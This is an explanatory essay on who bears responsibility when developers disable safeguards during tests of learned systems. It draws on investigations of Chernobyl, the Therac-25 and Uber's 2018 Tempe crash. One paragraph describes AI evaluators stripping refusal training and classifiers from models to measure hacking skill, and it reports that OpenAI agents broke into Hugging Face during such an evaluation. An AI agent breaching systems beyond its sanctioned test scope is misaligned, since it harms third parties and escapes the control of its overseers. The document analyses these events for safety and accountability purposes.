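# Who Is Responsible When Developers Switch Off Safeguards in Tests of Learned Systems

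## Safeguards, tests and the difference between cause and blame

Developers of learned systems often test them with some protections switched off. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from handwritten rules. Self-driving cars run on such software, and so do AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A safeguard is any feature, person or procedure meant to prevent or limit harm. A test runs with reduced safeguards when the developer deliberately turns off or weakens protections it uses in normal operation. If such a test hurts someone, it may be easy to establish that a protection was off, but deciding who is responsible is harder, partly because people mean different things by "responsible".

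In an invented case, a company tests a delivery robot on a university campus. The engineers have turned off the sensor that cuts the motor when anything comes within a metre, because it kept stopping the robot for blown leaves. An employee walks behind the robot with a stop button, but she is reading a message on her phone. A site manager was supposed to close the footpath to the public but forgot. The robot runs into a student who is not involved in the test and breaks his ankle. The engineers, the employee and the site manager could each have prevented this. An accident investigator, a regulator and a judge might each do their work well and still name different people.

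### Why developers turn protections off

A safeguard that triggers when nothing is wrong can cause problems. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may get hit from behind, and engineers learn little from a test that keeps stopping. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It covers the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. Uber had designed its software to hold back braking for one second after it detected an emergency. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which developed the company's self-driving cars, told the NTSB that it worried about extreme manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist. During that second, the software could check the hazard, or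 the vehicle operator (the person in a test car who must watch the automated system and take over when needed) could step in.

Two systems can also interfere with each other. Uber's test cars were Volvos with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Those features worked when a person drove but were disabled whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that they regarded the two systems as incompatible. The radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misread the other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritize between braking commands if both systems sent them. These look like solvable engineering problems, since Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available alongside its own software after the crash.

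Developers of AI models also switch off safeguards to find out what a model can really do. A publicly released model normally has two protections against dangerous requests. It is trained to decline them, which is called refusal, and a separate program, called a production classifier, screens its activity and blocks what is dangerous. Both get in the way of a capability evaluation, which is a test that measures the most a model can do. If a model declines to break into a computer, the evaluator learns little about its skill, and someone who later finds a way round the refusals may discover that the model is more dangerous than the test suggested. So evaluators often remove the protections. This seems reasonable, but it differs uncomfortably from the other two reasons, false alarms and interference, which are defects that better engineering might remove. Here the evaluator turns the protection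 off because it works, while trying to bring out the most dangerous behaviour available. OpenAI's agents were undergoing an evaluation of their hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### What the other layers are worth

Whether turning a protection off was dangerous depends on what else protected the people around the system, and none of these reasons settles that. Engineers use the term "safety redundancy" for a further layer of protection that still works when another fails.

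Suppose that each of the campus robot's three layers fails independently in one emergency out of ten. All three then fail together, and someone is injured, in one emergency out of a thousand, or one out of a hundred with the sensor off. Now suppose instead that nobody ever closes the footpath and the bored employee misses half of all emergencies. One emergency in twenty then ends in an injury with the sensor on, and one in two with it off. Turning off the sensor multiplies the risk by ten in both cases, but it adds 9 injuries per thousand emergencies in the first case and 450 in the second.

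Layers of protection seldom fail independently, so removing one can matter less or more than it would if they did. If two sensors both fail in the dark, removing one adds little risk at night. But people who monitor machines lose attention when the machine nearly always works, an effect known as automation complacency, so the human layer tends to weaken as the machine improves. A developer who turns off an automatic protection and relies on a person watching to make up for it has probably overestimated the person.

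The NTSB reasoned similarly about Uber. The Board assumed that a system under development would have limitations and sometimes fail, and it found that the danger depended on the redundancies and other measures around the system. It criticized Uber for deactivating Volvo's features "without replacing their full capabilities". On this view, a developer may turn off a protection if it puts something equally good in its place, and an investigator should check whether it did.

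### Cause, contributing factor, fault and liability

Investigators commonly identify causes by asking whether the accident would still have happened had one thing been different. Lawyers call this counterfactual test the but-for test. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the NTSB's counterpart, reviewed its use in both fields in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) and found that it works well in most situations.

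Applied to the campus case, the test changes one thing at a time and leaves everything else as it was. If the sensor had been on, the robot would have stopped a metre short of the student. If the employee had looked up, she would have pressed the button. If the footpath had been closed, the student would not have been there. Each of the three failures passes the test, so each is a cause, but the test does not rank them. Calling one of them *the* cause adds a judgement, perhaps about which failure was the most unusual, which person should have known better, or which failure would be cheapest to fix. The student's decision to walk that way also passes the test, though nobody would blame him for it.

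The but-for test can also miss causes. In the standard example, which the ATSB takes from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, two huntsmen independently shoot and kill a third person at the same moment. The victim would still have died if either one of them had not fired, so the test implies that neither huntsman caused the death. The same could happen on the campus if two engineers, neither knowing about the other, each sent the command that turned the sensor off. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed counting a condition as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Each engineer's command forms such a set with the open footpath and the distracted employee, so each command counts as a cause. The ATSB notes that this version does not solve every problem with the but-for test and that few people have adopted it.

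"Contributing factor" sounds like a weaker word for cause, but its meaning varies from one body to another. In the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* it covers anything without which the accident, its serious consequences or another contributing factor would probably not have come about, so all three campus failures qualify. NASA has used the term for something that may have contributed but whose removal would *not* by itself have prevented the accident. By that definition none of the three qualifies, and NASA would file them under causes. The NTSB issues a formal statement of "probable cause", meaning what brought the accident about, and then lists contributing factors after it. (The phrase has nothing to do with the "probable cause" that American police need for an arrest.)

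Someone is at fault when their conduct falls short of what others could reasonably expect of them. The student was a cause of his injury without being at fault. If the site manager had also failed to record the test in a logbook that nobody reads, he would be at fault for that omission even though it caused nothing. Legal liability is a consequence the law imposes, usually a duty to pay or a punishment. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong personally, such as an employer who has to pay for an employee's carelessness.

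Courts do not separate cause and blame as sharply as the definitions suggest. In a 1991 case quoted by the ATSB, Chief Justice Mason of the High Court of Australia considered the usual two-step approach, in which a judge first uses the but-for test to settle causation in fact and then asks whether the defendant is responsible in law. He thought this approach gave the but-for test too much weight, and that value judgements have a place in deciding causation. One of his colleagues disagreed and wanted the but-for test to be the only test of causation, with everything else treated as a separate question. If Mason was right, a court that finds that the engineers "caused" the injury has already made a judgement about how they ought to have behaved, while an accident investigator who uses the same word has not.

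### Three kinds of inquiry

A safety board is an independent public body that investigates accidents to prevent future ones, without deciding liability. A regulator enforces rules, can refuse or withdraw permission to operate, and can impose penalties. It can often act on a risk before anyone gets hurt. A civil court decides whether one party owes another compensation, and a criminal court decides whether to punish.

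Courts, regulators and safety investigators also need different amounts of certainty. A civil claimant must show that their case is more likely than not, and a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The ATSB cites American research that puts the civil standard at or just above 50 per cent and the criminal one at 90 per cent or more. Lawyers are reluctant to use such figures, although jurors in one experiment could not reliably tell the standards apart without them. Regulators' standards vary, but US federal agencies usually apply the civil one in formal hearings, as the Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The ATSB asks whether a factor "probably" contributed, which it defines as a likelihood of 66 per cent or more, using a scale from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

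This can change the result. If engineers replayed the campus accident and concluded that an attentive employee would have stopped the robot in six runs out of ten, a civil court could find that the employee's inattention caused the injury. The ATSB could not call it a contributing factor, and would probably report it as an "other factor that increased risk".

But the ATSB is also more permissive than a court in one respect. A court asks how strongly a factor relates to the injury itself, whereas the ATSB asks only whether each factor probably led to the next one in the chain. Suppose the sensor, if on, would have prevented the injury with 90 per cent probability. A rule requiring a second signature would have kept the sensor on with 70 per cent probability, and a safety manager, had the company employed one, would have introduced the rule with 70 per cent probability. Multiplying along the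 chain (crudely, as if there were no other route to the accident), the rule would have prevented the injury with 63 per cent probability and a safety manager with 44 per cent. A civil court would have trouble attributing the injury to the absence of a safety manager, but the ATSB could list that absence as a factor because every link is above 66 per cent.

In this way a safety board can look further back into a company's decisions than a court can. This seems valuable when safeguards have been reduced, since the people who approve a test without a protection may do so long before the accident and far from where it happens. The ATSB has had to answer the concern that its method is biased towards organisational explanations, and the concern has some merit, because a long enough chain of causes can include almost any management decision. The method is easier to defend if nobody has to pay or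 go to prison because of its findings.

### How US law keeps the Board out of court

Two rules largely separate the NTSB's findings from lawsuits. Under section 831.4 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the Board's investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, and the Board does not conduct them to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Companies can take part as "parties", but here the word means helpers with technical knowledge. A company's representative may not be a lawyer or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Other government agencies may also take part, but not in deciding the probable cause.

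The second rule is a statute, section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code. It forbids anyone to use any part of a Board accident report, as evidence or otherwise, in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. Without such a rule, companies would have a reason to say as little as possible to investigators. Australian coroners face this difficulty even though they do not formally assign blame either. The ATSB quotes two legal scholars, Ian Freckelton and David Ranson, who describe the inquest as "an ideal forum" for finding material for a later civil claim.

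The statute bars only the "Board accident report", not the "factual accident report". According to the federal regulation *§ 835.2 Definitions* (eCFR), the first contains the Board's determinations and its probable cause, and the second contains the results of the investigator's work. Litigants may use the factual report, and the Board does not object. However, a factual report can contain conclusions that the Board's employees may not testify about, according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Scope of permissible testimony*.

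Whether a litigant can use a factual finding depends on which document it comes from. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, in which one side argued that it had used only factual findings from a Board report. The federal court in western Washington struck out the report anyway, along with the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it. So if the Board had investigated the campus accident, the student's lawyers could use a factual report to show the jury that the sensor was off, but they could not show the jury the Board's opinion that turning it off had made the test more dangerous.

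Section 1154(b) mentions only civil actions for damages, not criminal trials or a regulator's proceedings against a company. The Board also has a role in enforcement. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), it hears appeals from pilots and mariners whose certificates the Federal Aviation Administration or the Coast Guard has acted against, and in that role it decides whether a particular person broke the rules.

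## Two earlier disasters with safeguards removed or blocked, 1985 to 1992

Two disasters in the 1980s raised the question of missing safeguards long before self-driving cars did. In April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine blocked several protections for a test, and their reactor exploded. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses after its manufacturer replaced hardware protections with software. Neither disaster involved a learned system, but the Chernobyl investigators changed their minds about who was to blame, and the Therac-25 kept injuring people partly because hospitals did not hear about each other's accidents.

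### The turbine test at Chernobyl

If the Chernobyl station lost its outside electricity supply, its diesel generators needed time to start. The engineers ran the test to find out whether a turbine still spinning after they had cut its steam could drive essential pumps for 40 to 50 seconds. Earlier attempts had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly.

The test plan called for a reactor power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. The grid controller in Kiev asked for a delay, and when the crew resumed late on 25 April, the power collapsed to about 30 megawatts. They could raise it to only 200, and to do that they had to pull most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, out of the core. They went ahead with the test anyway. At 01:23:04 the next morning they cut the steam to the turbine, and 36 seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which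 should have driven all the rods back in. Instead, the power surged and destroyed the reactor within seconds. The explosion killed two workers, and 28 more people died of acute radiation syndrome within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

In its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1, the safety advisory group (INSAG) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described three sets of protections that the crew had blocked. The crew had isolated the emergency core cooling system, which supplies water if normal cooling fails, so that it would not start by accident during the test. They had disabled the automatic shutdowns that respond to water level and pressure in the steam drums, which separate steam from water, because both readings were fluctuating and a shutdown would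 have ended the test. They had also blocked the shutdown that follows when both turbines stop, so that they could repeat the test if necessary.

The group put most weight on the last of these, writing that "this trip would have saved the reactor". It did note that the design was dangerous at low power, when the reaction sped up as the cooling water turned to steam. But it called the crew's errors and violations the major factors, and described the violations as wilful.

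### What the blocked protections would have done

Six years later the group withdrew much of this. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, draws on newer calculations and a 1991 report by a Soviet commission led by the engineer N. A. Shteynberg. It re-examines the blocked protections and finds that probably none of them would have prevented the accident.

The chief engineer had authorised the crew to switch off the emergency cooling, and the group still thought, as it had in 1986, that this did not cause the accident. But it objected that the crew had left the system off for about eleven hours while the reactor ran at half power, and took this as a sign that the station treated its protections lightly. The first report had been partly wrong about the steam drum protections. The crew had broken a rule by failing to reset the water-level protection to its stricter setting,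 but the protection stayed active at the looser setting throughout. They had also lowered the threshold of the pressure protection, but the rules allowed this, and that protection stopped the turbine, not the reactor.

The group also changed its view of the crew's decision to block the automatic shutdown that would have stopped the reactor when the turbines stopped. The station's procedures required the crew to block it at such low power. The group now thought that leaving it on might well have destroyed the reactor when the test began, slightly earlier than the actual explosion.

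The reason was the emergency shutdown itself, which nobody had switched off. Most control rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so an emergency shutdown first raised the reaction rate in the lower part of the core. With nearly all the rods fully withdrawn, this could happen across the whole reactor at once. Full insertion took 18 seconds, which was too slow to undo the damage.

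The crew did break an important rule by withdrawing so many rods. The station's procedures called for a shutdown if the reserve in the core fell below the equivalent of 15 rods, and later calculations put it at 8. According to INSAG-1, the operator had clear warning of this from a computer printout just before the test. But the Shteynberg commission found that engineers had worked out the figure after the accident, at a different power station, from a magnetic tape. At Chernobyl, the computer that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. The operators also thought the rule was there to keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that breaking it could cause the shutdown system to raise the reactor's power.

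Some of the designers did know about the rods. Engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and the chief design organisation told the other plants that it would restrict full withdrawal of the rods. It never did, and apparently everyone forgot.

The group still thought that the crew's critical actions had been "most ill judged", and it was most critical of their decision to change the test plan on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one intended. But it now said responsibility also lay with the designers, the regulator and a lack of what it called safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. It declined to say for certain which flaw set off the explosion, and argued that this did not matter much if several could have done so. That position is reasonable for a safety investigator but would not satisfy a court.

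### Why the first account was wrong

The investigators learned more with time, but some Soviet experts had a better explanation before INSAG wrote its first report. INSAG wrote that report in about a week, relied on what Soviet experts told it, and did not try to work out alternative explanations. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the reactor, wrote to the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov. Volkov blamed the design of the core, not the operators. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government scientific council that reduced the causes to personnel errors. According to the Shteynberg commission, these decisions led to the one-sided account that the IAEA received.

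The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported at the time that the Soviet delegation had conceded several design flaws, although an IAEA analyst told the newspaper that the accident "certainly was human error". But the delegation left out the flaw in the rods, which Soviet experts acknowledged publicly only in 1987.

In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test, to ten years in prison. He served three and was released before INSAG published its revised account, which he also rejected. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) disputed, among other things, the claim that the cooling water had been close to boiling as it entered the core. He had an obvious interest in the matter, but he had also been present at the test. Some sources still give the original account. The European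 Nuclear Society wrote in a fact sheet that the accident happened when the crew switched off safety systems for a test.

Finding a safeguard switched off does not settle what it would have done if it had been on. The counterfactual test requires a correct understanding of the system in the state it was actually in, and at Chernobyl the people who best understood the system had designed it. An investigator should try to get that understanding from someone other than the designers.

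The comparison with learned systems fails in at least two ways. Nobody could rerun the Chernobyl test with the turbine shutdown switched on, so experts argued over models for years. The developer of a learned system can often repeat a test in simulation with the safeguard restored, although the system may behave differently from run to run and the result may be a frequency rather than a yes or no. The Chernobyl operators also worked for a different organisation from the designers and could fairly say that nobody had told them about the rods. That excuse is much weaker for a company that tests its own software, though it may still be strong for the employee it assigns to watch the test.

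### The Therac-25 and its missing hardware

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it could burn a hole in the patient's tissue.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware circuits that prevented this by keeping the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 relied largely on software instead. AECL had adapted that software from older machines, where mistakes in it mattered less because the hardware provided a backup. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university teaching page, AECL's first safety analysis of the new machine did not cover the software.

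Much of what the public knows about the accidents comes from Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner were academics who worked from publicly available documents. No public body ever investigated the accidents officially, as Leveson noted in *Medical Devices*, and so the information remains partial. These are the six known overdoses:

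| Date | Hospital | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Kennestone, Georgia | Survived with lasting injuries and sued |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Badly injured; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Needed surgery and skin grafts; minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Paralysed; died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
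| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Died of complications from the overdose |

In the March accident at Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake, and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. One part of the program then moved the turntable to suit electrons, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose that was far too low. The operator was used to such interruptions, so she pressed a key to proceed.

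The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The first dose felt to him like an electric shock, and he was getting up from the table when the second hit him. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000.

### How the manufacturer explained the injuries

After the Hamilton accident, AECL modified its machines and claimed that this had made them at least 100,000 times safer. That claim helped convince the staff at Yakima that the machine could not have caused the striped burn on their patient's hip. They considered a reaction to chemotherapy and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL replied to their questions in February 1986 with two pages of technical reasons why neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have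 caused the damage. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries to other patients.

A month later AECL sent engineers to Tyler. After a day of testing, they could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested an electrical fault. One of them reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled that he asked about other accidents and AECL's staff said they knew of none. Leveson and Turner find this odd, as AECL surely knew about Hamilton and Yakima. An independent engineering firm ruled out an electric shock. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and it fatally injured another patient on 11 April.

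This time Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They found that it depended on how fast she typed. The next day an AECL engineer said he could not reproduce the error. He succeeded only after Hager explained that it depended on typing speed.

The Therac-20 provided something close to a but-for test of the missing hardware. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started to use it. He traced this to the same software error. The students were making corrections in unusual ways, and the protective circuits shut the machine down before the beam could come on. The error was therefore only a nuisance on the Therac-20, but it killed people on the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits.

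Leveson and Turner explain in detail the programming error for which AECL could reasonably have been blamed, but they think it matters less than the decision to build a machine that depended on software for its safety, since almost any complex program will behave unexpectedly under some conditions. The industry has not entirely accepted this view. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

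### Who had to report

Since December 1984, US rules had required manufacturers and importers to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, when they learned that a device might have caused a death or serious injury. Hospitals and doctors had no such duty. The FDA therefore depended heavily on a company that did not believe its machine could overdose anyone, and hospitals could ask only that same company. Leveson and Turner also point out that fear of liability and lost business makes it hard to learn the details of engineering mistakes. AECL was already facing the lawsuit in Georgia when it answered questions from Tyler.

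Congress changed this with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. The act required hospitals and similar facilities to report, within ten working days, deaths connected with a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They also had to send the FDA regular summaries.

It is unclear whether this law would have prevented the second accident at Tyler. None of the earlier patients had yet died of an overdose, so the hospitals' individual reports would have gone to AECL, which already knew about several of the injuries and had explained them away. The summaries might have helped more, because the FDA could have compared burns in Georgia, Washington and Texas. Even then, someone at each hospital would have had to suspect the machine. The blown fuses in Chicago were near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and nobody connected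 them with a danger to patients until after the deaths at Tyler.

So a duty to report is weak if it rests only on the company that would have to admit the fault, and the reports need to reach someone who can compare them. Extending the duty to users helped with medical devices because hospitals have their own staff and records and see the patients directly. This does not work as well for tests of learned systems, where the developer is often both the manufacturer and the user. The reporting rules for automated cars have the same problem. A report on a learned system may also be less useful to others. Once Hager had described the typing speed, AECL could reproduce the fault on its own machine. A learned system may not repeat its mistake when tested again, and the developer may have retrained it by the time a report arrives.

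## The protections that were off in the 2018 Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, with a vehicle operator behind the wheel. The evidence was much better than at Chernobyl because the car had recorded its speed, what its sensors detected and how the software classified it, and cameras had filmed both the road and the operator. The NTSB used these records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The records show that several layers of protection were missing. Uber had deliberately removed or weakened most of them, usually for a reason that made some sense on its own.

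### The last six seconds

The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path, partly from its class, since a vehicle in a lane usually continues along that lane, and partly from its earlier positions, which the NTSB calls its tracking history.

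Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's tracking history and treated it as new. It also assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking steadily from the car's left to its right, and a few successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification and prediction |
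|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, no predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
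| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; software detects an emergency but does not brake |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Still in the car's path; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed during the last seconds mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

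The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have predicted that she would cross, because Uber had not included crossing the road among the possible goals for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed there. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies.

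These were limitations of unfinished software, not features anyone had switched off, and the NTSB mainly criticized Uber for not preparing for them. Much of the problem also came from how Uber had designed the software to use its classifications. Uber chose to have the software discard the tracking history, and it also chose the braking limits described below.

### Volvo's warning and brakes

Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, sold together as City Safety, could detect pedestrians and bicyclists as well as other vehicles. Volvo had given Uber the access to switch both off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. The airbags and seat belt tensioners kept working. Uber broke no federal safety standard by turning off the warning and automatic braking, since no standard required a car to have them.

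The NTSB's final report separates two decisions by Uber. Uber limited its own software's braking because it was worried about false alarms, and it turned off Volvo's system because the two systems interfered with each other. Early news coverage gave a confusing account of these reasons. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reported, from the NTSB's preliminary findings, that Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Automotive Fleet reported the same reason and added that Uber had confirmed the finding.

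Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The car could miss her without stopping because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

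This result calls for some caution because Volvo ran the simulation itself, assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and had Herzberg walk in a straight line at constant speed. Also, according to the NTSB, City Safety can avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph and cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The car was travelling between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated brakes came on. A cut of 28 mph would have left it at about 16 mph, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 10 mph.

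However, the simulation left out any benefit from the warning. The car would have been about 48 metres from Herzberg when the warning sounded, and at full braking it could have stopped in about 22 metres. The operator would therefore have had about 1.3 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake hard in time to stop before reaching her. That is little time, but even a late reaction would have reduced the car's speed.

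Physical tests broadly support Volvo's claim. Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In earlier tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates new cars for safety, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided an adult crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph, slower than the car in Tempe was going.

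The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, criticised Uber in August 2018 for turning the system off. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, told Claims Journal (2018) that Herzberg might have lived if the system had been able to intervene. The NTSB similarly wrote that the standard equipment "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. The system would very likely have reduced the speed of the impact, and it may well have prevented it.

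### One second without braking

Uber's software could brake by itself in an emergency, but only within limits. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* defines an emergency as any situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by slowing at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or by increasing its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). The first limit is about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity. The second is a limit on jerk, which measures how abruptly the braking builds up.

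When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a pause the NTSB calls action suppression. It used the time to check the hazard and look for another path, but it did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the car could then avoid the collision within both limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

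Under these rules, a situation counted as an emergency only if the car could no longer avoid the collision within the limits. A second later, the car was about 18 metres closer and usually needed to brake even harder, so the software would brake hard only if the object had moved out of the way or the software had changed its estimate of the danger. If a person was in front of the car and stayed there, the operator was the only effective protection. Uber had intended the operator to be the main protection in emergencies.

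Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

The NTSB accepted that a short pause might be technically reasonable. It was more critical of Uber's decision not to brake when a crash was unavoidable, which it found had increased the risk of testing on public roads. The false-alarm argument is also weaker at that point, because a false alarm is less likely if the software still detects a person in the way after a second of checking, and any reduction in speed makes the injuries less severe. Yet Uber's rules allowed the least braking in this situation.

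### What harder braking would have achieved

A rough calculation illustrates how much each limit mattered. It ignores the delay before brakes take effect and assumes that the software recognised the danger when it actually did, 1.2 seconds before impact.

The car was then travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. According to the recorded speeds, it averaged about 18.5 metres per second from then until it hit Herzberg, so about 22 metres were left. The distance a car needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

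- At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², 19.3² / (2 × 7) is about 27 metres, so the car could not have stopped in time. It would have reached Herzberg at about 18 mph.
- Tempe police measured the road's grip and found that this car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it needed about 21 metres and would have stopped just short of her. A brake delay of a tenth of a second would have used up the margin.

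Both figures assume full braking from the first instant, which Uber's limit on jerk did not allow. At that limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the car had left. Starting from no braking, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. The real figure might have been a few miles per hour lower because the car was already slowing for its turn. At the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

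The limit on how fast braking could build up (the jerk limit) mattered more than the limit on how hard the car could brake, although the one-second pause has attracted more attention. The pause and the rule against braking to soften a crash also create a problem for the but-for test. If Uber had dropped only the pause, the rule would still have prevented hard braking, because the car could not have avoided the collision within its braking limits. If Uber had dropped only the rule, the car would have started to brake 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late to matter. Removing either alone would have made almost no difference, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly clear both, as with two huntsmen who fire at the same moment. Even removing both would have reduced the speed by only a few miles per hour unless Uber had also relaxed the jerk limit.

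Earlier recognition would have helped far more. Within both of Uber's limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, so the software would have had to recognise the danger about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then it had been tracking Herzberg for more than three seconds, but it was predicting that she would continue along the next lane. Volvo's brakes would have come on only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, but the car travelled almost 4 metres in that time, and Uber's software then waited a second before responding.

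The car also did not have to stop completely to avoid hitting Herzberg. The damage to its front was slightly to the passenger side of the centre, so she had crossed more than half its width when it hit her. If it had braked at 7 m/s² at once, it would have reached that point about 0.4 seconds later. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved about half a metre further, which might or might not have been enough to get her and the bicycle clear.

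### The people in the car and the people watching them

When the operator in the crash started work in the summer of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* calls them the pilot and the co-pilot. The pilot watched the road and had to be ready to take over, while the co-pilot noted unusual behaviour by the software, called out road signs and communicated with the base. In the autumn of 2017 Uber phased out the co-pilot, and this operator began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

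Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car was an operational decision that allowed it to put more test cars on the road. It had also installed a tablet that made it easier to record events, and it believed that one person could now handle both recording and watching the road. But that person had to look away from the road, at least occasionally, to use the tablet. The NTSB also pointed out that a second person can notice hazards and remind the first to pay attention. Such reminders help counter automation complacency. The operator in the Tempe crash had already completed the loop 73 times with the software driving.

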